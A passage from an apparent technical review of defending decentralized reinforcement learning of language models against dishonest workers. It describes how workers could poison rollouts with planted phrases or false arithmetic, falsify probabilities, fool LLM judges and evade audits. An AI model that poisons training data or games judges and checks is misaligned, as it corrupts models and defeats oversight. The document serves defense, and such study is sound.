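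Even companies that own all their machines often separate grading from generation. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a cluster in which one group of machines generates the rollouts and separate services grade them. Each prompt has a label identifying the service that grades it, such as a program for comparing mathematical answers or an isolated environment for running code. A trainer with outside workers could use the same design, and only generation would be outside its control.

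Correct grading still leaves a problem if the reward formula is too generous. Miahi and Belilovsky trained a 7-billion-parameter model on grail with this reward for programs:

reward = 0.7 × share of tests passed + 0.1 for valid syntax + 0.1 for the right format + 0.1 for showing reasoning

A program that fails every test can therefore earn 0.3. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a small difference counts as much as a large one when it is the only difference in the group. Suppose a worker submits 16 failing programs, 15 of which also have the wrong format. The rewards are 0.3 for one program and 0.2 for the others, and the first program's advantage is 3.87, the same as if it were the only correct answer in the group. An attacker could plant a phrase in that program without solving the problem. Grail's trainer favors groups with more reward per token, so it might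 well have skipped such a group. A simpler defense is to discard any group that contains no correct answer.

### Numbers the trainer can compute for itself

INTELLECT-2's workers also reported advantages, and validators checked that these fell within a range. A range check can't detect impossible combinations, such as a group of 16 rollouts that all have positive advantages. The trainer can avoid this problem by ignoring the reported values and calculating the advantages itself, which requires only the group's rewards, according to the formula in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*.

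Having the trainer compute token probabilities takes more work but offers a similar benefit. INTELLECT-2's trainer computed the old probabilities used in GRPO's ratio for numerical reasons, which also prevented workers from falsifying them.

For example, suppose a token's old probability was 0.6 but a worker reports 0.2. Before any training, the ratio is 3 instead of 1. If the rollout has a negative advantage, the first update pushes the model away from this token three times as hard as it should. If the advantage is positive, the ratio is already above INTELLECT-2's limit of 1.2, so the token contributes nothing to the update. A worker could therefore choose which tokens the model learns from without changing the text or the rewards. INTELLECT-2 capped the ratio at 4 for negative advantages, which would have limited the damage.

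Grail's workers report token probabilities, and its validators check a sample of them against their own calculations. In the version that erfanMhi describes, the validator picks 32 positions and calculates the difference between the two probabilities at each one. The rollout passes if the median difference is at most 10%. No honest rollout failed in about 430,000 trials on three types of GPU, and the highest median was 6.6%. But a median ignores extreme values, so a worker could falsify one probability in ten and almost certainly pass. Using the median is safe only if the trainer doesn't use the reported probabilities in its updates.

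### Fresh weights and safe files

A checksum on downloaded weights mainly protects honest workers, who could otherwise lose their place because of a damaged download. INTELLECT-2 used SHA-256, a cryptographic hash for which nobody knows how to make two files with the same result. In April 2026, Grail replaced SHA-256 with xxh3-128, which made hashing about ten times faster and cut the time for a 7-billion-parameter model to one or two seconds. The new hash detects accidental damage just as well, but it was not designed to resist deliberate forgery. Anyone who distributes weights through servers they don't trust should keep a cryptographic hash and sign it.

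INTELLECT-2's relay servers kept only the last five checkpoints, partly to save disk space. At about 22 minutes a step, each checkpoint was available for a little under two hours. The limit prevents a slow worker from downloading a checkpoint too old to be useful, but it has no effect on a worker that saved an old copy.

Prompts can help establish when a worker generated a rollout. Grail's prompts depend on a random value from the current window, so a worker cannot prepare answers in advance or resubmit a file from an earlier window. In INTELLECT-2, a worker could calculate its prompts for later steps and answer them early with an old checkpoint. Neither system's prompts show which checkpoint the worker used, so the activation fingerprint still has to detect an old one. Grail's trainer also records the age of each stored rollout, picks newer ones more often and deletes those that are too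 old.

A badly formed file can stop training even if nobody intended harm. INTELLECT-2's validators checked that each file had the right columns and that the trainer's software could load it. Grail's validators also check that the token numbers belong to the model's vocabulary. Looking up a number outside the vocabulary can crash the program.

These checks must work in the configuration that the trainer runs. Parts of grail's code relied on Python's "assert" statement, which Python skips in optimized mode. The April release replaced these statements with explicit errors. It also made validators skip the window when a checkpoint arrives without its settings. Previously, they fell back to default settings and judged every worker by the wrong standard.

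### Rollouts that use tools

The methods described so far assume that the model answers a prompt without outside help, but many newer tasks let it run programs, search the web or edit files during a rollout. *Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) explains that the model writes a tool call as ordinary text, but the call acts on something outside the text, and the software inserts the result into the rollout before the model continues.

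The model did not write the tool results inserted into its output, so a sampling check has to skip them. A fingerprint covers them, but it would match even if a worker had invented them. Trainers usually exclude tool results from the update, as *VeriGraph* (2026) does for agents that analyze data. This prevents the model from learning to imitate the results, but it still learns from its own responses to them. The trainer should determine for itself which tokens are tool results, because a worker that supplies the labels can mark an edited part of the answer as a tool result and avoid the sampling check.

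A validator needs an exact record to check such a rollout. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, lists what to record for each tool call, including the tool, its inputs, its result and the later steps that used the result. The record should store the model's own text as tokens, because the same sentence can often be divided into tokens in several ways. *Rufus-Air* (2026) and *ProRL Agent* (2026) preserve the model's original tokens instead of converting the conversation to text and back. An error in that conversion could make an honest worker fail a sampling check.

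How much a validator can replay depends on the tool:

| Part of the rollout | What a validator can do | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own text | Apply the usual checks, using the recorded tool results | Whether the results were true |
| A calculation or program without internet access | Run it again in the same software environment | Differences caused by timing or uncontrolled randomness |
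| Changes to files or a database | Restore the starting state and repeat the calls | Little, if the environment is fully reproducible |
| A web page or search | Fetch it again and compare the stable parts | Changes since the rollout, or pages that differ between visitors |
| A message or purchase | Replay it in a simulation | What happened outside the simulation |

Several projects have built environments that a validator could replay. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) describes one that can return to a saved starting state. *Learning What to Change* (2026) trains an educational assistant with 16 tools and starts all eight rollouts in a group from identical copies of a workspace. It saves the workspace before the first action, after every tool call and at the end, so a grader can detect a change that the model later reversed. A script plays the student, which removes another source of variation.

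The grader should examine the saved state instead of a summary of the work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that a summary can differ from what actually ran, so a reward based on the summary may credit work the agent never did.

Saved states could also reduce the work of checking long rollouts. A validator could load the state before one tool call, repeat only that call and compare the result with the next saved state. But if one of a rollout's 50 calls has a false result, repeating five randomly chosen calls has only a 10% chance of finding it, so a worker that needs to falsify just one search result would usually avoid detection.

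Web pages are harder to check because their content changes. *Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs for Reinterpretation-Resistant, Post-Seal Claim-Local Auditing* (2026) distinguishes replaying a stored record from running the tools again. A hash can show that the record hasn't changed since the worker sealed it, but the worker may have sealed a false page. GenLayer's *Intelligent Contracts*, a guide for programs that use web data on an open network, recommends requiring an exact match when a source always gives the same output. Otherwise, validators usually repeat the task and check that the important values agree within a stated tolerance. An attacker could still alter a sentence that the comparison ignores.

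The safest arrangement for outside workers is probably for the trainer to run the tools. The worker would generate text until the model makes a tool call, then send the call to the trainer's server and receive a signed result. A network delay of a tenth of a second per call would add only five seconds to a rollout with 50 calls. The server would also record every call, including those from rollouts the worker never submitted, which would make selective submission easier to detect. *Rufus-Air* already runs its tools in isolated virtual machines and keeps the software that controls them on separate machines, though its model also runs on trusted hardware.

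None of these tool-using systems appears to accept rollouts from anonymous workers. The tasks in Grail's miner guide involve no tools, and Miahi and Belilovsky leave training on longer agent tasks to future work.

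## Screening rollouts for harmful content and limiting their effect

A trainer can also examine the text of a rollout before learning from it, or limit how much a single rollout can change the model. Blagoev and colleagues tested two ways of screening text against attacks they designed. In the likelihood check, each participant uses its own copy of the model to look for tokens the model would not have generated. In the judge defense, a separate language model accepts or rejects the answer based on its text.

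| Planted behavior | Likelihood check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted phrase | Stopped | Stopped |
| Unwanted library | Stopped | Stopped |
| False arithmetic | Not stopped | Learned until about iteration 50, then unlearned |
| Needless length | Not stopped | Not stopped |

### Rejecting unlikely tokens

In these experiments, honest participants sampled each token from the model's 50 most probable candidates, so an honest rollout should contain no token from outside that list. The check runs each rollout through the model in a prefill and rejects it if any token falls outside the top 50. A validator that already computes token probabilities can add this test with almost no extra computation.

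The inserted phrase fails because, at the start of a solution about laptop prices, the model gives at least 50 other tokens a higher probability than "hail", and a single token ranked that low is enough to reject the rollout. The name of the attacker's library presumably fails for the same reason.

The false arithmetic passes because the check accepts any token among the model's 50 most likely, even one with a probability of one in a million. After "2 + 2 =" the model is almost certain of 4, but Blagoev and colleagues suspect that 5 is usually among the other 49. Long answers pass because the model did write them. Blagoev and colleagues point out that a shared seed and exactly reproducible computation would expose the false sum, but they did not test this.

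The check also depends on every worker using the same cutoff. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that GRPO training lets the model sample from its whole vocabulary. If the tokens outside the top 50 have a combined probability of 0.01% at each position, about 63% of honest 10,000-token rollouts would contain at least one of them and fail. A trainer that uses this check must therefore fix the cutoff in the sampling settings, and should allow for shifts in token rank around 50th place.

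The check doesn't work at all in a swarm where every participant trains a different model.

### Using another model as a judge

A judge works in either kind of network because it needs only the text. Blagoev and colleagues used Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, which has about nine times as many parameters as the models in training. Their prompt asks the judge to examine every sentence and calculation, write down its criticisms, and then answer yes or no. The verdict counts as 1 or 0 and multiplies the ordinary reward:

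reward = correctness of the answer × judge's verdict

They chose a yes-or-no verdict over a ranking because the honest models write mostly gibberish early in training, so a ranking would place a poisoned solution well above the honest ones.

To measure the judge's accuracy, they collected 100 poisoned rollouts of each of two kinds and judged each one four times. For honest work, they used the reference solutions from GSM8K, leaving out a few in which the judge had found real mistakes. The table gives the share of rollouts that each judge accepted:

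| Judge | Inserted phrase | False arithmetic | Honest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, with written reasoning | 38% | 7.4% | 83.2% |
| 14B, with written reasoning | 3.75% | 1.54% | 74.75% |
| 14B, verdict only | 86% | 19.44% | 95% |
| 32B, with written reasoning | 37% | 1.23% | 96% |

Written reasoning helps the 14B judge a great deal, but also makes it reject a quarter of the honest solutions. The 32B judge is better at arithmetic and accepts nearly all honest work, but it also accepts more than a third of the rollouts with the inserted phrase. Its reasoning often failed to mention the phrase as irrelevant. Blagoev and colleagues expect larger models to focus on the task and ignore the surrounding text. They may be right, but size alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the 7B judge missed the phrase just as often. The 14B judge may be stricter with this particular prompt. Asking the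 32B judge about irrelevant text in a separate question would be worth trying.

Blagoev and colleagues conclude that a 14B judge is enough for a model of any size. This seems too strong, since the evidence comes from grade-school mathematics. INTELLECT-2's problems were much harder, and a judge can't check steps beyond its ability.

The honest models learned the false arithmetic even though the judge accepted only 1.54% of it, and the reason is unclear. Suppose an attacker fills a group of 12 with six poisoned copies and six failures. The advantages of the poisoned copies add up to 6 without the judge, but to only about 0.16 on average with it, if its verdicts are independent. Perhaps they are not, and the judge consistently accepted a few particular solutions. The later unlearning is easier to explain, because the honest models' own false sums often lead to a wrong answer or are rejected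 by the judge.

### The price of rejecting honest work

If the judge rejects a quarter of honest answers, the trainer needs about a third more correct rollouts to keep the same number. The effect on learning is probably worse, because a rejected answer stays in the group with a reward of 0. If the judge wrongly rejects two of the 8 correct answers in a group of 16, the six it accepts get an advantage of 1.29. The two it rejects get −0.77, the same as a wrong answer, so GRPO makes the model less likely to write them even though they are correct.

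A trainer could instead remove rejected rollouts from the group before computing the advantages. Mistaken rejections would then do less harm, but training would no longer push the model away from harmful behavior that the judge detected.

The real rejection rate could also be higher than a quarter, since the test used solutions from a dataset and a model's own correct answers are messier. Lou and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in rollouts that had earned a positive advantage, and it found between 1,942 and 3,119 affected tokens at each checkpoint they examined. A judge told to reject any rollout with a faulty step would reject many of these, although nobody had tampered with them.

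For the same reason, a rejection is weak evidence that the worker is malicious. If 50 of 1,000 correct rollouts contain an inserted phrase, the judge rejects about 48 of those and about 240 of the 950 honest ones, so five in six rejections are mistakes.

### Attackers who know the defense

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of the likelihood check or the judge against an attacker who knows how it works, so their success rates are best read as upper limits.

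The likelihood check looks easy to evade. An attacker can run the model and pick any of the 50 permitted tokens at each position, which gives about 312 million five-token sequences. Most are nonsense, but an attacker who wants the model to recommend a product or leave out a warning can probably find a suitable wording, especially in the middle of a solution, where the attacker can write a natural lead-in.

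An attacker can also run its own copy of the judge and submit only rollouts that pass. At an acceptance rate of 3.75%, finding one takes about 27 attempts on average. The judge samples randomly, so a rollout that passed once may fail the next time, but the attacker can test each candidate repeatedly and keep those that pass most often. In experiments by Blagoev and colleagues, too many poisoned rollouts passed by chance when the judge sampled from more than its ten most likely tokens, while always taking the most likely token worked very poorly.

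Judges can also be fooled by trivial text. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) cites cases in which empty symbols or nonsense earned a passing grade. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes how a model can discover such tricks during training. Multiplying the two rewards gives some protection, because a rollout that fools the judge still needs a correct answer to earn a reward. But if a worker adds a sentence that persuades the judge, GRPO reinforces that sentence along with the rest of the rollout. The honest models could then learn to write it too, and the judge would start accepting their poisoned answers.

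Needlessly long answers require a different defense. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a token limit suited to the task, though an attacker can still write up to the limit. INTELLECT-2's length penalty should work better, since an overlong correct answer receives a lower reward than the other correct answers in its group. Favoring groups with more reward per token, as grail does, also discourages long answers, but it may favor answers that skip the reasoning.

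### Three defenses that fail

The *KL penalty* is a common way to limit how much a model changes during training. It lowers the training objective as the model's token probabilities move away from the original model's. Blagoev and colleagues tried it against the inserted phrase with weights of 0.01 and 0.1, but it gave minimal protection and slowed honest learning. INTELLECT-2 used a weight of only 0.001, and grail left the penalty out.

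The penalty's formula probably explains this. In the form that *DeepSeekMath* introduced, the penalty pulls back on a token that has become more likely than it originally was, but the pull can't exceed the penalty's weight. With a weight of 0.1 and half of the group poisoned, the pull is at most 0.1, while each token of a poisoned rollout has an advantage of 1. A weight large enough to cancel that advantage would also cancel most of what the model learns from honest answers.

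Discarding rollouts with unusual rewards is an idea from *federated learning*, in which many machines train one model on their own data. Blagoev and colleagues argue against it, though they didn't test it. Early in training, the filter would remove the rare correct answers that the model needs to learn from. A poisoned rollout also earns the same reward of 1 as any other correct answer, so it doesn't stand out in a group where most answers are correct.

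They tested letting each model judge incoming rollouts, which would remove the need for a separate judge. At first the 1.5-billion-parameter models wrote mostly gibberish and seldom reached a verdict. Later, in every experiment, the models collapsed into answering yes to everything. GRPO rewarded them for high-scoring solutions but never for correct verdicts, and accepting every high-scoring solution earned the most reward. A frozen copy of the model would avoid the collapse, but a copy from the start of training would be too weak to judge.

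### Limits on the size of an update

Trainers already use several limits to keep training stable. These limits help against broken software, stale rollouts and crude sabotage, but much less against a correct answer that contains harmful content.

INTELLECT-2 caps the probability ratio at 4 for rollouts with a negative advantage. Ordinary GRPO limits the ratio only for rollouts with a positive advantage. Jaghouar and colleagues found that the missing limit was a major cause of spikes that could make the model collapse. If a token in a wrong answer has a ratio of 100 and an advantage of −0.58, it contributes −58 to the objective without the cap and −2.3 with it. The cap never applies to a poisoned rollout, because a poisoned rollout has a positive advantage.

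The limit of 1.2 for positive advantages does apply. If a token's probability could grow by only a factor of 1.2 in each round, an inserted word would need about 72 rounds to go from one in a million to one half. The limit doesn't guarantee this slow pace, because a token stops contributing only after its ratio has passed 1.2, and a single update can overshoot. Templar Research set grail's upper limit slightly farther from 1 than its lower limit so that unlikely but useful tokens could gain probability faster, but this also helps unlikely tokens that are harmful.

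*Gradient clipping* limits the size of a whole update. The gradient is the list of changes to the model's weights computed from a batch of rollouts. If its overall length exceeds a threshold, the trainer shrinks every change by the same factor. INTELLECT-2 used a threshold of 0.1, which keeps one bad batch from wrecking the model. But clipping doesn't change the update's direction, so the poisoned part keeps its share. That share may be large, because *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) also shows that unlikely tokens tend to dominate updates. Suppose the honest rollouts in a batch would produce a change of length 0.1, and the poisoned ones a change of length 0.3 in an unrelated direction. After clipping, the poisoned part has a length of 0.095 and the honest part 0.03, so the attack also slows honest learning by about two thirds.

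grail's single ratio for each rollout makes training on old rollouts less noisy, but it hardly registers a short insertion. If five tokens in a 300-token answer become ten times as likely and the rest stay the same, the length-adjusted ratio is only 10^(5/300), or about 1.04. Limits on individual tokens would have cut off all five. There is also some doubt about its stability. Senghaas and colleagues saw rewards collapse with this method in a trial for INTELLECT-3 with a lag of eight steps, whereas grail's training was stable with rollouts up to eight updates old. The two lags may not be comparable, so a trainer should test the method at its own lag.

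Discarding groups with equal rewards doesn't stop an attacker who writes whole groups, because the attacker already includes wrong answers to raise the advantage of the poisoned answers, which makes the rewards unequal.

Newer systems also compare the trainer's probability for each token with the probability recorded by the generating software. INTELLECT-3 ignores a token if the ratio is below 0.5 or above 5, and drops the whole rollout if any token's ratio is below 0.00001. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes a similar filter. Both companies could trust the recorded probabilities because their own software produced them. An outside worker can insert a phrase, compute its probabilities with a prefill and report those, so the ratio is close to 1 and the phrase passes the filter.

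*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a filter that drops a rollout if its advantage is negative and the current model has moved too far from the one that generated it. This suits a company worried about training instability, but the filter keeps every high-reward rollout.

### Giving unlikely tokens less credit

Blagoev and colleagues write that an ideal defense would reward each token separately, so that a model could learn from a poisoned solution without learning the poison. They consider this impractical because it requires a model that already performs the task well. Lou and colleagues' method, TACO, roughly approximates this defense and needs no extra model. It reduces the credit for tokens that look like mistakes in otherwise successful rollouts.

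TACO compares the chosen token's probability with what the model would expect at that position:

risk = average log-probability the model expects + log α − log-probability of the chosen token

The setting α, between 0 and 1, determines how unusual a token must be to count as risky. If the risk and the rollout's advantage are both positive, the trainer multiplies the token's advantage by 1 − λ(1 − e^(−risk)), where λ sets the largest possible reduction.

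With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, for example, a word that is one of 1,000 equally likely choices has a negative risk and keeps full credit. If the model assigns 4 a probability of 99.9% and the rollout has 5 instead, the risk is high and the 5 gets only about half of the credit. Because TACO takes the model's confidence into account, it can reduce the credit for the false sum that the top-50 check misses.

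On eight benchmarks, TACO raised the average score by about 3.2 points over GRPO for Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, so the protection may not impair learning from honest rollouts. But Lou and colleagues designed it for honest errors and did not test it against attackers. TACO slows the learning of a planted phrase but does not stop it, because λ is less than 1 and the phrase therefore always keeps some credit. As the phrase becomes more likely, its risk falls and it regains full credit.

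### Correcting rollouts from compressed models

A trainer may not need to reject every rollout from a compressed model. Companies that own their hardware increasingly generate rollouts at 8-bit precision on purpose, because it is faster, and then correct for the difference. The usual correction is an *importance weight*:

weight = token's probability under the trainer's model ÷ its probability under the model that wrote it

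If the compressed model gave a token a probability of 0.30 and the full model gives it 0.24, the compressed model writes that token more often than the full model would, so the trainer multiplies the token's contribution by 0.24/0.30, or 0.8. Very large multipliers make training unstable, so trainers cap them.

*FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) capped the weights at 2. With this correction, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model learned about as well from 8-bit rollouts as from 16-bit ones, but without it, accuracy fell noticeably. 8-bit generation was 10 to 20% faster for that model and 30 to 50% faster for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model.

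Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AIS*, found that a fixed cap recovers only part of the loss. Their method adjusts the strength of the correction for each batch. It corrects more when the two models' probabilities differ widely, and less when a few very large weights would dominate the update. The scores are percentages:

| Rollouts | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | Qwen3.5-9B, AIME 2025 | Qwen3.5-9B, MATH500 |
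|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 36.70 | 69.50 | 83.20 |
| 8-bit, no correction | 26.81 | 60.00 | 71.00 |
| 8-bit, fixed cap | 34.23 | 66.67 | 72.30 |
| 8-bit, adaptive correction | 43.33 | 73.33 | 85.60 |

Zhou and colleagues suggest that 8-bit rollouts sometimes beat 16-bit ones because the rounding errors add useful variety. But AIME has only 30 problems, so the lead of 43.33 over 36.70 is a difference of two problems and may be luck. The drop in scores without correction is more convincing because it appears in all three columns. It also indicates how much undetected compression could lower scores, at least if every worker used it.

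Killian (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a cap that tightens for tokens the model is more confident about. This cap had the highest average score of the methods compared on three mixture-of-experts models. Gholipour and colleagues describe another option, in which the trainer runs its own model at the workers' lower precision.

Compression to 4 bits is harder to correct. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that with one 4-bit method, 18.6% of token ratios fell outside 0.8 to 1.2, so ordinary clipping can silently discard them.

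All these corrections depend on knowing which model generated the text. A worker that secretly uses an 8-bit copy can report the full model's probabilities, which makes every importance weight 1 and leaves the error uncorrected. INTELLECT-2's trainer could not have made the correction either, because it computed both probabilities in its ratio with its own full-precision weights.

A trainer with outside workers could instead publish an official 8-bit checkpoint and require everyone to use it. Validators would check fingerprints and sampling against that copy, and the trainer would compute the weights itself with one extra prefill per rollout. Workers could then generate faster without breaking the rules, and each full download would be about half the size. None of the public networks appears to have tried this.

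## Deciding how many rollouts to check and how to penalise failures

Checking a rollout may take a fifth to a third of the GPU time needed to generate it, so validators usually check only a sample. The share they check is the *audit rate*. A trainer can set the audit rate and the penalties so that cheating loses money, but this may do little against a worker who wants to damage the model.

### When cheating stops paying

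Suppose a worker receives a fixed payment for each rollout and has put down a deposit. If a validator catches it cheating, it loses both. On average, cheating then costs more than it saves when

audit rate × (pay + deposit) > saving

In an invented example, the pay is 1, the saving from cheating is 0.5 and the audit rate is 5%. The expected loss from cheating is 0.05 × (1 + deposit), which exceeds 0.5 only if the deposit is more than 9. If the check detects only half of the cheating it examines, the deposit must exceed 19.

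The formula assumes that workers can't predict which rollouts the validators will pick. Jaghouar and colleagues give this unpredictability as the reason for INTELLECT-2's workers to be honest every time. *Proof of Sampling* (2024) describes a protocol in which a worker submits its result before learning which validators might review it. Jaghouar and colleagues don't publish INTELLECT-2's audit rate or the size of its penalties, so it is unclear whether workers would have benefited from cheating.

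A trainer can require a smaller deposit if a worker that fails one check loses its pay for the whole batch. In the same example, a worker that cheats on all 100 rollouts in a batch saves 50 but has a 99.4% chance of failing at least one check and losing 100. If it cheats on only one rollout, it saves 0.5 and has a 5% chance of losing 100, for an expected loss of 5. Cheating loses money on average in both cases, even with no deposit. However, an honest worker also loses a whole batch's pay if one of its rollouts is wrongly rejected.

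A ban is a weaker penalty than its length suggests. In grail, a two-hour ban covers about 20 windows, but the worker loses only its profit for that time, because it can switch its GPUs off or rent them out. If profit is a tenth of its pay, the ban costs it about two windows' pay. A worker that can cheaply register again under a new name may lose even less.

Paying in a cryptocurrency adds another risk. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Bittensor's token fell 15% on the day grail's developer announced it was leaving. If both the pay and a deposit of 9 were in that token, that fall would cut the expected loss in the example from 0.5 to 0.425. The worker would still save 0.5 on computing, so cheating would become profitable. A trainer should therefore set the deposit well above the minimum.

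### Why deposits do not stop a saboteur

A saboteur does not mind losing money, so what matters is how many bad rollouts reach the trainer before a validator catches one. This table uses the same invented pay and saving, and assumes that the check recognizes every bad rollout it examines:

| Audit rate | Deposit must exceed | Bad rollouts that get through first, on average | GPU time for checks, compared with generation |
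|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49 | 99 | 0.2–0.3% |
| 5% | 9 | 19 | 1–1.7% |
| 20% | 1.5 | 4 | 4–7% |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 10–17% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 20–33% |

At an audit rate of 5%, a saboteur can collect 19 payments before it loses a deposit worth 9, so the attack may make money. Holding back pay for a few days would let the trainer cancel those payments, but the model would already have been trained on the rollouts. A larger deposit makes the attack more expensive, but only a higher audit rate reduces the number of bad rollouts that get through.

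A trainer can get more protection from the same number of checks by selecting its training data before validators check it. Templar Research report that grail's workers produced three to four times as many rollouts as the trainer could use. If validators used most of their checks on the selected rollouts, they could check 15 to 20% of the training data with the same number of checks as it takes to cover 5% of all submissions. They would still need to check a few unused rollouts if the trainer pays for those too.

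### The chance of finding rare bad rollouts

If a share q of the rollouts is bad and a validator checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For a large pool of rollouts, this gives:

| Share that is bad | 100 checked | 400 checked | 1,000 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 87% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 33% | 63% |

Wang and colleagues use an approximation to choose how many values to sample from a hidden state, and it also works for rollouts. If a fraction q of rollouts are bad, the validator needs to check about ln(1/δ) ÷ q rollouts to keep the chance of missing every bad one below δ. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, that is about 150 checks if 2% are bad and 600 if 0.5% are.

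A small number of poisoned rollouts may be enough to matter. A worker that writes a whole group of 16 can fill half of it with poisoned copies, which maximizes their influence within the group. Those eight copies are 0.2% of a round of 4,096 rollouts, the size INTELLECT-2 used. A validator that checks 100 rollouts per round has only an 18% chance of seeing any of the eight. If the attacker repeats this every round, the validator has about a 98% chance of catching it within 20 rounds, but on average between four and five poisoned groups get through before one is caught. Nobody appears to have measured how many such groups it takes to plant a behavior in a large model.

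Finding one bad rollout is useful mainly if the trainer then removes everything else the worker submitted. If the trainer discards only the rollouts that fail a check, 100 checks in a round of 4,096 rollouts will remove about 2% of the poisoned rollouts.

Grail's validators saved time by checking only a sample of workers, and only a sample of those workers' rollouts. If a validator checks a quarter of the workers in each window, a cheating worker has at most a 25% chance of being checked, however many bad rollouts it submits. Checking a few rollouts from every worker removes this limit. New workers should get more checks than established ones because they have no track record to lose.

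These probabilities apply only to faults the check can detect. A worker that generates rollouts honestly but submits a biased selection of them may pass even if every submitted rollout is checked.

### Checking before or after training

INTELLECT-2 checked files before training on them. The trainer in grail learned from rollouts that the validators were still checking, so bad rollouts from a trusted worker could influence about three updates before anybody noticed.

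The difference is smaller than it sounds, because neither system checked every rollout, and an attacker whose rollouts weren't sampled affected the model in both. Checking first helps against the attacks that the validators find, and in INTELLECT-2 it usually took less than a minute.

Templar Research observed that one bad window did not destabilize learning, but the window may still have done lasting damage. A better test would start two training runs from the same checkpoint. In one run, an attacker would supply a known share of the rollouts for a single window, and each of the attacker's rollouts would contain a phrase that is easy to count. The researchers would then count the phrase in the output of every later checkpoint and compare the two runs' accuracy on held-out problems. They would need to repeat the test with different attacker shares and several random seeds, since reinforcement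 learning results vary a lot between seeds, as Templar Research points out.

The test should also cover repeated attacks. An operator with several trusted identities can rotate them, so that one cheats for a window while the others serve their bans. With two-hour bans, 21 identities could in principle put bad rollouts into every window, though each would need extra time after its ban to rebuild its record.

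As a compromise that keeps grail's fast schedule, the trainer could start learning immediately but wait for the validators before publishing the next checkpoint. If they found serious cheating, the trainer would go back to the previous checkpoint and lose about six minutes of training. Templar Research do not describe such a step.

### How often honest workers fail

SYNTHETIC-2 is the largest public test of these penalties. Prime Intellect's false positive rate of 0.000925% counts all 37 penalties as mistakes, but the rate is higher when measured by machine. The 1,253 GPUs included 92 machines with eight GPUs each and 517 other GPUs, so there were at most 609 machines. If each penalty hit a different machine, at least 6% of the participants lost money in a three-day project. If the same few machines failed repeatedly, the share was much smaller. Prime Intellect also does not report how many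 of the four million samples it checked. If it checked 5%, for example, the failure rate among those samples was 20 times the published figure.

A trainer can measure how often its validators miss cheating by running its own workers that cheat deliberately, for instance with a compressed model or an old checkpoint. If the validators catch all 300 rollouts from these workers, the trainer can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 1% of rollouts with that kind of cheating. The result is weak evidence about cheating methods the trainer did not think of.

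When several machines shared a large model and the final fingerprint was wrong, SYNTHETIC-2's stage-by-stage replay also identified which machine to blame. Suppose the second of four machines used compressed layers. The third and fourth would compute correctly from a bad input, and the final fingerprint would fail. The replay would match the first machine's output and differ at the second, so only the second would lose its deposit. This is fair to the later machines, and the validator runs the replay only after a failure. But if the fourth machine had cheated as well, the replay would stop before reaching it.

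When cheating is rare, even a fairly accurate check can penalize more honest workers than dishonest ones. Wang and colleagues chose thresholds for VeriLLM that reject 1.9% of honest runs and miss 0.15% of dishonest ones. If 10 of 1,000 runs are dishonest, the check will probably catch all 10 but also reject about 19 honest runs, so about two-thirds of the penalties would be mistakes. A trainer that checks five rollouts in a batch and rejects the batch if any of them fails would also reject about 9% of honest batches at these thresholds.

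Busy workers need a much lower rate of false failures. In tests of grail's probability check, no honest rollout failed in erfanMhi's 430,650 trials, but the true rate could still be as high as about 7 per million. One benchmark worker with eight A100 GPUs produced 4,477 rollouts per window. If 5% were audited, it would face nearly 54,000 checks a day, and at 7 false failures per million it would be wrongly banned about once every three days.

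Software faults may be a larger danger than numerical drift, because they can affect every honest worker at once. erfanMhi describes one in grail's test for improbable tokens. Validators calculated token probabilities without the temperature and repetition penalty that the workers used, so some honest rollouts seemed to contain tokens with a probability of zero. A trainer can limit the harm by automatically suspending penalties when many unrelated workers start to fail the same check. Before taking a worker's deposit, it should repeat the failed check on another type of GPU, because the same machine would probably reproduce the same drift.

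### Immediate bans and accumulated evidence

Grail treated a wrong fingerprint as a *hard failure* and banned the worker immediately. It treated a low 10th percentile of token probabilities as a *soft failure* and banned the worker only if a significant fraction of its sampled rollouts in one window failed this way. Templar Research do not give that fraction, but an invented example shows the tradeoff. Suppose that 2% of honest rollouts fail the test, and the validator checks 20 rollouts per window and bans a worker if at least six fail. An honest worker then has about a two-in-a-million chance of being banned in any window. A worker that tampers with a tenth of its rollouts has only a 2.4% chance of being banned in any window, even if every tampered rollout fails, so it could continue for about 40 windows.

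The validator can do much better by adding up failures across windows. After 20 windows it has checked 400 rollouts from each worker. On average, about 8 of the honest worker's rollouts and 47 of the dishonest worker's will have failed, so a limit of 25 would separate them almost perfectly. This works against slow, persistent cheating, but a worker that does all its damage in one window will have finished before there are enough checks to identify it reliably.

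Some failures should not lead to a penalty because the validator can't tell which worker is at fault, as can happen with copied work. Workers on Grail publish credentials for reading their storage so that validators can fetch the rollouts. Other workers can presumably use the same credentials to copy them. When two files match, the validator can tell that somebody copied but not who. A change to Grail's code compares the upload times and penalizes only the worker it identifies as the copier. If the times don't identify the copier, it records a warning and penalizes neither worker. The upload times come from the storage service's record of when each file was last modified, so an honest worker that uploads its file a second time could look like the copier. Workers could avoid the problem by encrypting their files until the window closes.

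There is still little public evidence about how paid workers behave. In November 2025, Blagoev and colleagues knew of no active decentralized reinforcement learning system that paid its workers, and they simulated their attackers. The best account of real cheating comes from grail's early deployment, where workers cheated to earn more money. No published report describes a worker on a live network deliberately poisoning a model, which may mean that it has not happened or that nobody has detected it.

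### Identity splitting

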